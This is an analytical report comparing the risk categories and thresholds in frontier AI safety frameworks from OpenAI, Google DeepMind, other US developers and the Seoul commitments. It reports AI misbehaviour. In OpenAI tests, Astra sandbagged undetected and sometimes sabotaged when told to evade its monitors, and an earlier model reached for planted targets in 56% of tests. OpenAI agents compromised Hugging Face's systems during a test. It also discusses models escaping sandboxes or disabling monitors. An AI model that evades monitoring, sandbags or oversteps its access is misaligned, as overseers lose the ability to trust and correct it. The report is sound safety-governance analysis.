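# Risk categories in Chinese, Gulf, Korean and US frontier safety frameworks

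## What a frontier safety framework is and how a hazard gets onto its list

A frontier safety framework is a published document that lists severe hazards from advanced AI models and sets out how an organisation will assess and limit them. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Most frameworks come from companies and cover models those companies build. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a document by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year.

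Frontier safety frameworks cover a small part of the risks an AI company has to manage. Developers usually have broader policies for problems such as privacy, offensive output and fraud. A framework adds scrutiny for harms so large that developers want to prevent even the first case. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an association of large US developers, the core of most frameworks is an if-then rule: if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer must take certain measures before releasing it or training it further.

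### From hazard to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the rule to biological weapons. The hazard is that a model could help someone with only basic training make a known biological agent. OpenAI tests for this with questions on five stages of making such a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Some of the questions, which experts in the field wrote, are about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong.

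OpenAI then compares the results with a threshold it calls High. A model reaches High when it gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders, and it must protect the model against theft. A further threshold, Critical, applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could run the whole synthesis through laboratory equipment without a human. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

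An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs test scores and other evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold, then makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. On 1 September 2026 the company announced its first model at a Critical threshold, in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing it from step to step. Two weeks earlier, the company had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but the newest published version is still the one from April 2025.

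### From California to Seoul

The Frontier Model Forum traces frontier safety frameworks to late 2023, when the US developer Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published a primer on the idea. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version of its framework, which is archived as *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents.

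Companies outside the United States took up the format at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists nine American signatories; one Chinese, Zhipu; two from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute; two from South Korea, Naver and Samsung Electronics; Cohere of Canada; and Mistral AI of France. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A comparison of eight companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, lists two prominent Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, as non-signatories.

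Each signatory promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) requires each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company takes measures to reduce it. The company must explain how it chose those thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. If no measure would keep the risk below the threshold, it must not develop or deploy the model.

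The text does not list hazards. Each company could decide which dangers counted as severe, and whether to express a threshold as a capability of the model, an estimate of risk or something else. Tech Monitor pointed out at the time that the parties had not agreed on a common and precise definition of the thresholds. Companies were to seek input from their home governments "as appropriate" and to align their thresholds with international agreements that those governments had joined. On the summit's final day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, though not from China, issued a separate statement. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that the statement's examples of severe risks included help for malicious actors in acquiring chemical or biological weapons, and AI that can evade human oversight.

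The Seoul commitments did not require companies to list biological weapons. If a Korean and an American company both do, they may have reasoned alike, listened to the same experts or borrowed from each other. American companies do borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that its criteria for choosing hazards draw partly on Meta's framework and that some of its reporting practices parallel Anthropic's.

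### Seven hazards, with untidy borders

Seven categories cover most of what the American, Emirati, Korean and Chinese documents discuss.

- CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The concern is usually uplift, the extra ability that a model gives a person compared with the tools they already have.
- Cyber offence is the use of AI to find and exploit security flaws or to carry out attacks on computer systems.
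- Autonomous replication means that a model copies itself to other machines and keeps itself running without human help.
- AI research automation means that AI does the work of AI researchers, which could speed up development beyond what people can oversee. OpenAI's term is AI self-improvement.
- Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Definitions differ a good deal from one document to the next.
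- Harmful manipulation is the use of AI to change beliefs or behaviour at scale in ways that cause severe harm. Some authors call it persuasion.
- Content and social-stability harms come from what a model says. They include illegal, false or discriminatory content, and content that a state holds to threaten public order or ideology.

Loss of control is the hardest category to separate from the others. A model that replicates itself may be impossible to shut down. Research automation could also lead to loss of control, though more slowly, if AI systems change faster than their overseers can check them. Authors therefore often put self-replication and research automation under loss of control, or under a broader heading such as autonomy. The Frontier Model Forum, for instance, puts fully automated AI research under "advanced autonomous behavior", along with models that pursue goals their developers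 never programmed.

OpenAI similarly had a single category, Model Autonomy, until it split it up in April 2025. Self-improvement got its own thresholds because OpenAI considered it a distinct risk that needs distinct tests. Replication and long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) became subjects for research. OpenAI had mostly rearranged old hazards, although a comparison of the headings would suggest that it had discovered new ones.

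Other categories can also be split or overlap. OpenAI treats biological and chemical weapons as one item and nuclear and radiological weapons as another, so the label "CBRN" can obscure two separate decisions. OpenAI's definition of replication excludes harm that a model would do through abilities the company tracks elsewhere, such as hacking. A single false news story is a content harm, but using a model to aim ten thousand of them at voters before an election starts to look like manipulation. A comparison of frameworks therefore has to go by the harm each one describes, whatever the heading.

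### Who is writing, and for whom

Who wrote the document also matters. A company such as OpenAI, G42 or NAVER writes about its own models, so it can promise to hold back a release. A research laboratory may instead propose a framework for other developers to adopt, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory has done with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The laboratory can recommend a threshold but cannot stop another developer's launch. A state-backed standards body addresses a whole industry. China's is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which issued the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. Its audience includes firms that only build products on other people's models, and for them defamatory chatbot output is a more pressing problem than engineered pathogens.

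OpenAI's list emphasizes weapons and TC260's emphasizes speech, probably in part because the two documents have different purposes. OpenAI has rules on speech too, but keeps them in other documents. Its Model Spec, a separate statement of how its models should behave, bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, and the company investigates influence operations that use its products. OpenAI says its wider safety work addresses many harms below the bar for the framework. A national standard that aims to cover AI risk in general has no such reason to leave those harms out. The contrast may also reflect what Americans and the Chinese state fear, but a reader could easily mistake the effect of the documents' purposes for a difference between political systems. It is fairer to compare companies with companies, and a state standard with the laws and official codes of other governments.

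### Five ways to treat a hazard

Some hazards are neither fully included in a framework nor simply left out. OpenAI, for example, researches some dangers without setting a threshold for them, and has published its reasons for dropping another. This report uses five statuses to record these differences.

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Has a threshold | The authors state a level of capability or risk at which new measures become necessary | Biological and chemical weapons, for OpenAI |
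| Watched | The authors test or research the hazard without a threshold | Autonomous replication, for OpenAI |
| Named only | The authors mention the hazard but attach no test or threshold to it | Chemical and biological weapons in the Seoul ministers' statement, which is not itself a framework |
| Excluded with a reason | The authors consider the hazard, leave it out and explain why | Persuasion, for OpenAI |
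| Absent | The authors give the hazard no entry | Content that a state holds to threaten public order, for OpenAI |

Giving a reason for excluding a hazard is more informative than not mentioning it, because outsiders can argue with the reason. When a hazard isn't mentioned, readers can't tell whether the developer chose to leave it out or never considered it.

A hazard's status applies only to one dated document, so it can differ between versions of a framework and between documents from the same company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion until April 2025. In May 2026 the company published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address Californian and European rules, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

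### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI publishes its criteria for adding a hazard to its list. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes them by saying that the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A hazard has to meet all five criteria before OpenAI sets thresholds for it.

A weapon that could start a pandemic easily meets these criteria. "Plausible" means someone can trace a causal path from the model to the harm, and here the path runs from laboratory advice to a working pathogen to an outbreak. "Measurable" requires tests that closely track the danger, such as the questions on the five stages of weapon-making. OpenAI sets the threshold for "severe" at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it estimates that a new agent of the most dangerous class could kill millions.

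OpenAI considers a harm "net new" if the same sort of person could not have caused it at the same scale and for the same cost without frontier AI, using tools such as those of 2021. Biological weapons are old, but a novice who can make a dangerous pathogen would be new in this sense. The last criterion is met if people would feel the harm at once, or if it would be inevitable for lack of a feasible remedy, as with a contagious agent that nobody can recall after its release.

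Biased or offensive text meets OpenAI's plausibility criterion, because the causal path is obvious, and probably the measurability criterion, because developers can test for it. But an insulting paragraph does not injure thousands of people, and humans and older software produced plenty of such text before 2021. A developer who finds the fault can also usually correct the model, even if the correction comes too late for the person insulted. OpenAI has not published an assessment of biased text under its five criteria, but an ordinary case seems unlikely to meet them all.

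Damage that builds up gradually is a harder case. A biased model that screens job applicants for thousands of employers might do great economic harm without causing any single newsworthy event. The total harm could conceivably meet OpenAI's bar for severity, but it would still tend to fail the last criterion because it arrives slowly and employers could stop using the model. The five criteria therefore favour sudden catastrophes over slow ones, even when the total harm is the same.

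OpenAI's exclusion of persuasion is disputed. In April 2025 the company concluded that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, and argued that many of these risks need solutions at the level of society. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category when the company stopped testing for it specifically. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticised the new version for downgrading and excluding key risk areas. A medium rating does not show that persuasion could kill thousands of people, so OpenAI's conclusion may be correct under its own criteria. But outsiders cannot check the reasoning step by step, because the company did not say which of the five criteria persuasion risks failed.

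A hazard can be left off a framework's list of thresholds for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is, so the list is not a ranking of dangers. OpenAI, for example, moved nuclear and radiological risks to its research list, partly because the relevant knowledge is classified and the company cannot fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

The Frontier Model Forum uses criteria close to OpenAI's, but without "measurable". It says a risk belongs in a framework if the model adds to the danger that existing tools pose, the harm is severe and large in scale, a credible path leads to it, and it happens quickly or is irreversible. Its figure for economic damage is lower, in the tens of billions of dollars, while OpenAI requires hundreds of billions. Developers also disagree about the baseline for added danger. Some compare a model with what was available at a fixed date, which for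 OpenAI is 2021, and others compare it with what is already on the market. The Forum warns that a moving baseline can let risk increase gradually, since each new model adds only a little to the one before.

The Frontier Model Forum also claims that the risks in these frameworks are generally acknowledged across jurisdictions, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. But its survey covered only the frameworks of six member companies, all of them American. The criteria also reflect a particular view of harm. OpenAI measures severity in deaths, injuries and dollars. A government that considered public disorder a severe harm in itself could apply the same five criteria and produce a longer list.

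## OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

### The versions in force in December 2026

OpenAI's list of hazards is older than the models it now has to cover. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explained that models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that were hypothetical when OpenAI wrote them. No replacement seems to have appeared by December, so version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still applies. In that version, OpenAI said it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework again before any model reached it, but Astra reached that level before an update.

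OpenAI has since changed its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes three stages in a model's life: sandboxed research, use by OpenAI employees, and release to outsiders. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI also now believes that frontier training should happen without live internet access. These rules apply to capable models whichever hazard they pose.

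The newest known version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. It applies to the models of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reached version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. It has a separate compliance document for SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which Google cites as background to its own framework. The comparison below covers only OpenAI and Google. It does not assign a status to the hazards on Anthropic's list or show which thresholds Anthropic's models have reached.

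### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it could create a new route with no ready precedent.

OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice real help in making a known weapon, and Critical if it could help an expert make a new one or automate the whole process. OpenAI promises safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons, but it prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more damage, and it uses those tests as the indicator for the whole category. It could therefore underrate a model that is unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology.

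In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy given only a broad goal.

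OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would conclude this if a research agent is better than any human scientist or, later on, if models improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3 taking about four weeks.

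These thresholds trigger different measures. Under the framework's guidelines, a model that is High in cybersecurity needs the same protection against theft and misuse as one that is High in biology. It also needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful action that no user asked for, before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. For a model that is High in self-improvement, the guidelines list only protection against theft. OpenAI describes this level as a milestone by which it should have made progress on safety research and security, before the more dangerous Critical stage.

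Cybersecurity gets the extra requirement because a model that is good at hacking and can act for long periods without direction might break out of its sandbox or disable the software that monitors it. OpenAI would then lose its ability to track and limit the other hazards too. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misalignment inside the company, which the framework's first version had covered in a single sentence, but objected that only cybersecurity triggered such safeguards. It also called the framework a weak commitment because OpenAI generally doesn't say how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

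### What OpenAI only researches

OpenAI lists five research categories, which are hazards that could cause or contribute to severe harm but do not meet its criteria for tracking. They include autonomous replication and long-range autonomy. OpenAI considers its accounts of how these would lead to harm too immature for full tracking, but says they could qualify later.

Two more categories concern a model's behaviour under supervision. Sandbagging means that a model performs differently in tests than in real use, for instance by deliberately doing badly. "Undermining safeguards" includes deceiving overseers, colluding with the AI systems that monitor a model, and planting weaknesses in safety code. Both could make the tests and safeguards for other hazards worthless, though neither injures anyone by itself.

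These categories take effect through the tracked ones. If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI may require its case for the safeguards to hold up against any ability to undermine them that tests have found. If such a model is capable of long-range autonomy, OpenAI may also require a report on safeguards against misalignment. A model with the same deceptive abilities but no High rating would not trigger either response. If a model sandbags, OpenAI can look for a test that defeats the sandbagging or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities.

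Nuclear and radiological weapons make up the fifth research category. OpenAI moved them there in 2025 partly because the subject is classified. It also argued that a would-be bomb-maker needs fissile material, specialised equipment and expertise in ballistics, none of which a chatbot can supply. That argument is stronger for a nuclear bomb than for a radiological device, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI treats the radiological threat as related but distinct, and gives priority to nuclear research because it expects nuclear risks to be much more severe. It still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, and tests whether they do.

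### A second list inside OpenAI

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for Californian and European rules, uses different headings from its Preparedness Framework: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also sets a far lower threshold for severe harm. The model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, compared with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, under the Preparedness Framework.

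OpenAI has widened its definition of a severe outcome but hardly lowered its capability thresholds. It sorts models into three tiers for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, and sets none for harmful manipulation. For cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons, the second and third tiers repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. Keeping the thresholds similar may be reasonable, since the same ability could kill 60 people or 60,000. But it means the legal definition of the harm is a poor guide to when OpenAI would treat a model as dangerous.

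Loss of control is a bigger departure. OpenAI defines it as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. At the second tier, a model can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection across several kinds of tests. At the third tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and its overseers can no longer rule out that it is escaping their control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

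Nuclear and radiological weapons appear here under the CBRN heading, but the second and third tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI repeated its reasons for not setting a threshold for nuclear weapons, so the heading does not mean that it restored them to its list.

### Google's critical and tracked levels

Google has two kinds of threshold. A critical capability level is the minimum set of abilities that a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which are lower than the critical ones and concern "significant" harm. These are easy to confuse with OpenAI's tracked categories, which are OpenAI's most serious ones.

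Google sets one critical level and one tracked level for CBRN. A model reaches the critical level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm from severe attacks. It reaches the tracked level if it helps the same people enough to create a material risk of attacks that are significant but less than severe. Google applies both levels to all four kinds of weapon together and does not treat nuclear and radiological threats separately, so its threshold for nuclear weapons is general. OpenAI's threshold is narrower and more specific about what the model would have to do.

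Google's framework has only a critical level for cyber offence. A model reaches it when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm at a severe scale. Google measures that help against a world without generative AI. An outsider could compare OpenAI's description of a Critical cyber model with published test results and at least argue about whether a model qualifies. Google's wording is much harder to apply from outside because it depends on the company's internal scenarios and estimates.

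Google tests models with "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds designed to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. When a model crosses one, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but it may also include adjusting the alert threshold if Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable.

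At either kind of level, an external release requires safeguards, an assessment of the remaining risk, and approval from the responsible Google body. At a critical level, Google also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. For CBRN, cyber offence and manipulation, these conditions apply only to external release, because Google believes that background checks and access restrictions already deal with the risk of employees misusing a model.

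Google also recommends a level of protection against model theft for each critical level, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. It recommends the same modest level, "2+", for CBRN, cyber offence and manipulation. Google argues that automated defences and social adaptation would offset some of the serious damage a thief could do with a strong hacking model, and that stricter security would slow innovation.

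### How Google joined misalignment to AI research

Google's strictest security recommendations are for AI research automation. It recommends security level 3 for a model that has been used to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and level 4 for one that can replace any team at Google working on AI capabilities at about the same total cost. Someone who stole such a model could use it to build much stronger ones, so the theft might lead to every other hazard on the list. Google adds that level 4 would not do much good unless the whole industry adopted it.

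Version 3.1 of Google's framework puts research automation and misalignment in one domain with two steps. The lower step is a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use facts about where and how people are running the model, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when it has enough of both that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from its own use of the model, and may monitor the model's written reasoning.

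The higher step consists of the two research thresholds. Google joins the subjects because a model able to speed up AI research could worsen misalignment, misuse and wider social disruption at once, and reduce society's ability to manage them. On this view, deception becomes a severe danger mainly when the deceptive model is also helping to produce the next generation of models.

A drawback of the merger is that misalignment has no critical level of its own. A model that could evade oversight very well and break into computer systems, but was poor at AI research, would reach Google's tracked level for stealth and perhaps the critical level for cyber offence. The cyber level would require a safety case only for external release, and the stealth level would not require one at all. Google would still have to find the remaining risk acceptable before a high-risk internal deployment, where such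 a model might first cause trouble, but it would not need a safety case, the strongest form of argument in its framework.

This matters because OpenAI has already had an incident of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. The danger arose during a developer's internal testing, not from a customer misusing a released product.

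The table sets the two OpenAI documents beside Google's.

| Hazard | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Has a threshold | Has a threshold | Has a threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Watched | Watched | Has a threshold, as part of CBRN |
| Cyber offence | Has a threshold | Has a threshold | Has a threshold |
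| Autonomous replication | Watched | Named only, within loss of control | Named only |
| AI research automation | Has a threshold | Has a threshold, within loss of control | Has a threshold |
| Loss of control | Watched, under several headings | Has a threshold (exploratory) | Has a threshold (tracked level only) |
| Harmful manipulation | Excluded with a reason | Watched | Has a threshold (exploratory) |
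| Content and social-stability harms | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Google mentions replication only in passing, noting that protection against theft also makes it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company.

### Opposite decisions on persuasion

OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months later. Both companies had access to much the same research, so the difference probably comes from how they decide which risks to track.

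OpenAI argued that many persuasion risks need a society-wide response. In support, it cited its work with C2PA, a group that develops standards for showing where media came from, and its backing of state laws on media provenance in Florida and California. It also kept its bans on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying. The sentence that excludes persuasion refers to the framework's definition of severe harm, so OpenAI probably excluded it on grounds of severity.

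The blogger thezvi replied by quoting the Critical threshold from the first version of the framework, which described a model whose content could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such a model could surely cause severe harm. He thinks no society-wide response could cope with it, even with advance warning. He compares the High level to a person able to change a whole country, and considers that too dangerous to leave to others as well. He concedes that milder persuasion belongs elsewhere, but objects that OpenAI used the mild cases to justify dropping the extreme ones, when a preparedness framework is meant to look for dangers long before they arrive.

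This is a good objection, but it does not show that OpenAI should have kept its thresholds for persuasion. Nobody has demonstrated that the extreme kind of persuasion is possible. It would also be hard to predict with a test, because a campaign's success depends on its audience and on how the message reaches them. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that the hazard was too poorly understood to track.

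But OpenAI's research categories exist for that situation. They cover capabilities that fall short of the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI put nuclear weapons there but not persuasion. thezvi put OpenAI's argument to o3, one of the company's own models, and got back a recommendation to give persuasion at least this intermediate status. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence, but the proposal makes sense. OpenAI says it continues to study how persuasive its models are, and research status would have added regular reviews by the Safety Advisory Group and a recognised way back onto the main list.

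Google's threshold applies to a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with it. The change must be one that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google included this domain because its early research suggested that it might pose severe risks. It calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change a great deal.

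Google agrees with much of OpenAI's reasoning. It accepts that manipulation does harm more slowly than other forms of misuse and that society can defend itself, but it uses these points to argue against very expensive protection from theft, not to drop manipulation from its framework. OpenAI's criteria include a hazard only if it is sudden or irreversible, whereas Google considers speed and irreversibility when deciding how strict the safeguards should be. People who think a framework should cover only sudden or irreversible catastrophes will prefer OpenAI's approach, while Google's is better for anyone worried about a slow loss of public judgement, although nobody has yet shown that its threshold can be measured.

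Google and OpenAI also mean somewhat different things. Google's wording concerns people who interact with the model, such as a user who is persuaded by a chatbot over several weeks. It fits less well with a propagandist who uses a model to write thousands of posts for readers who never talk to it. OpenAI's governance framework covers that case directly, under influence operations and election interference.

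Thirteen months after dropping persuasion from one framework, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation in that document, a separate framework written with the European Union's code of practice in mind. The entry has no tiers. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better against these risks than testing a model beforehand. This is sensible for influence operations, since investigators can see a campaign only once someone runs it. OpenAI describes the subject as exploratory, at an early stage and liable to substantial change, in wording so close to Google's that OpenAI probably borrowed it.

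### The Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds have had the clearest effect on a release. OpenAI says it first treated a model as High in this category in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI made the designation firm on 1 September.

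OpenAI based it on several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

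The expert assessments are more relevant to the Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Astra built a complete attack on a hardened browser, in which opening a single file let it run commands on the underlying computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. These results cover one browser and one operating system, while the threshold requires success in "many" critical systems, so the designation involved some judgement and, if wrong, was too cautious.

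Later results make a broad ability more plausible. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and also rated it Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI credits the model with helping to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. Researchers using the model also found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, classed as high severity. The Linux figures come from OpenAI, but Mozilla's classification and the fixes it has begun to release give the Firefox result some outside support.

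### What the rating changed

OpenAI slowed Astra's development and stopped some of the work, although its rule for Critical models might suggest a complete halt. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some Astra training and testing continued because it already met the new security requirements. Many other jobs stayed on hold until engineers could move them to safer environments. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August.

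It is unclear how much of this delay the threshold caused, because OpenAI describes the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident, which had happened only weeks earlier. Other measures are more clearly tied to the rating. After 7 August, for example, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. Previously, it had required this only in training and testing. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

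OpenAI never had to apply the halt in its simplest form. It restricted development and strengthened its safeguards while the rating was still only a possibility. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had also concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release. This could be seen as the framework working as intended, because the early warning gave OpenAI time to prepare. But OpenAI itself decided when the evidence was conclusive and when the protection was sufficient, using a framework it had already called too narrow for the models it was building.

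OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Because of the Critical rating, OpenAI at first offered the model's strongest hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It likewise limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small set of vetted customers. So far, a Critical rating has delayed a product and given its users different levels of access, but has not kept it off the market.

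The safeguards also had to address the risk that the model might act harmfully on its own. OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and placed tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. A few days after the launch, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that an absence of failures in such tests does not prove reliable behaviour elsewhere, since models may recognise that they are being tested.

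When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests (sandbagging) without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because its written reasoning reveals less about what it is doing. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are only research categories, so these abilities could not have triggered a threshold of their own. They were considered in the decision because Astra had a high cyber rating, and the framework calls for a highly rated model's safeguards to withstand them. The results also come close to the second tier for loss of control in OpenAI's other framework, but that tier requires a model to evade detection reliably, and Astra did so only some of the time.

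### Which hazards can stop a model

On paper, the research automation category constrains releases less directly than the categories for biological weapons and cyber offence. OpenAI's guidelines for a High rating in research automation require only security against theft, and stronger commitments begin at Critical. In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening. This suggests OpenAI does not think any of its models has reached Critical in this category. However, the threshold depends on what a model can do, and a company could have a model capable of running its research without letting it do so.

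Google is stricter about research automation in one respect. At its critical levels for AI research, a model needs an approved safety case before high-risk internal use as well as before release. A developer can speed up its own research with an unreleased model, so a rule that applied only at release would come too late.

OpenAI and Google can both apply their frameworks less strictly when a competitor is less careful. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, find that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google considers other public models in its ordinary risk assessment, and may conclude that releasing its own adds little danger if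 those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. A threshold can therefore have less effect even if the company's list of risks stays the same.

OpenAI may also withhold a model for reasons that have no heading of their own in the Preparedness Framework. In November 2026 it said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because more time was needed to meet its safety standards. It linked its new standards to stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and did not attribute the delay to a biological, cyber or self-improvement threshold. Release now depends on whether a model stays within its instructions, as well as on which weapons it could help someone build.

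In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI has since proposed going further in that direction by having developers agree on common thresholds for general capability. The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could still monitor its model. Developers would not need a list of hazards to decide when they must stop and check, but they would still need one to know which kinds of misuse to guard against.

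## Other US developers, and the lists set by California and the European Union

OpenAI and Google disagree about persuasion, and the lists vary more when other American companies are included. Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA have each published a framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) surveys all five. Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since issued new versions. All five companies list biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but no two of their lists are the same.

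### Weapons, hacking and scams

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to what a model would have to do to cause them. For biology and chemistry, Meta wants to prevent people with low or moderate skill from getting known weapons, skilled groups from getting high-impact ones, and well-resourced groups from developing new biological agents. Meta rates a model High if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of these scenarios. It rates a model Critical if the danger arises during development, or if the model would be essential to an attack and Meta can't make the planned release safe.

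Meta sets no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons. Like OpenAI, it argues that access to materials is the real obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, and it is still working out whether and how to test for these risks.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025) instead apply one set of thresholds to all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Amazon has a single level, which a model reaches if its guidance would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. Microsoft grades models from low to critical. A model is rated high if it meaningfully helps someone with a general scientific education develop and deliver a known weapon, or helps an expert develop and deliver a new one.

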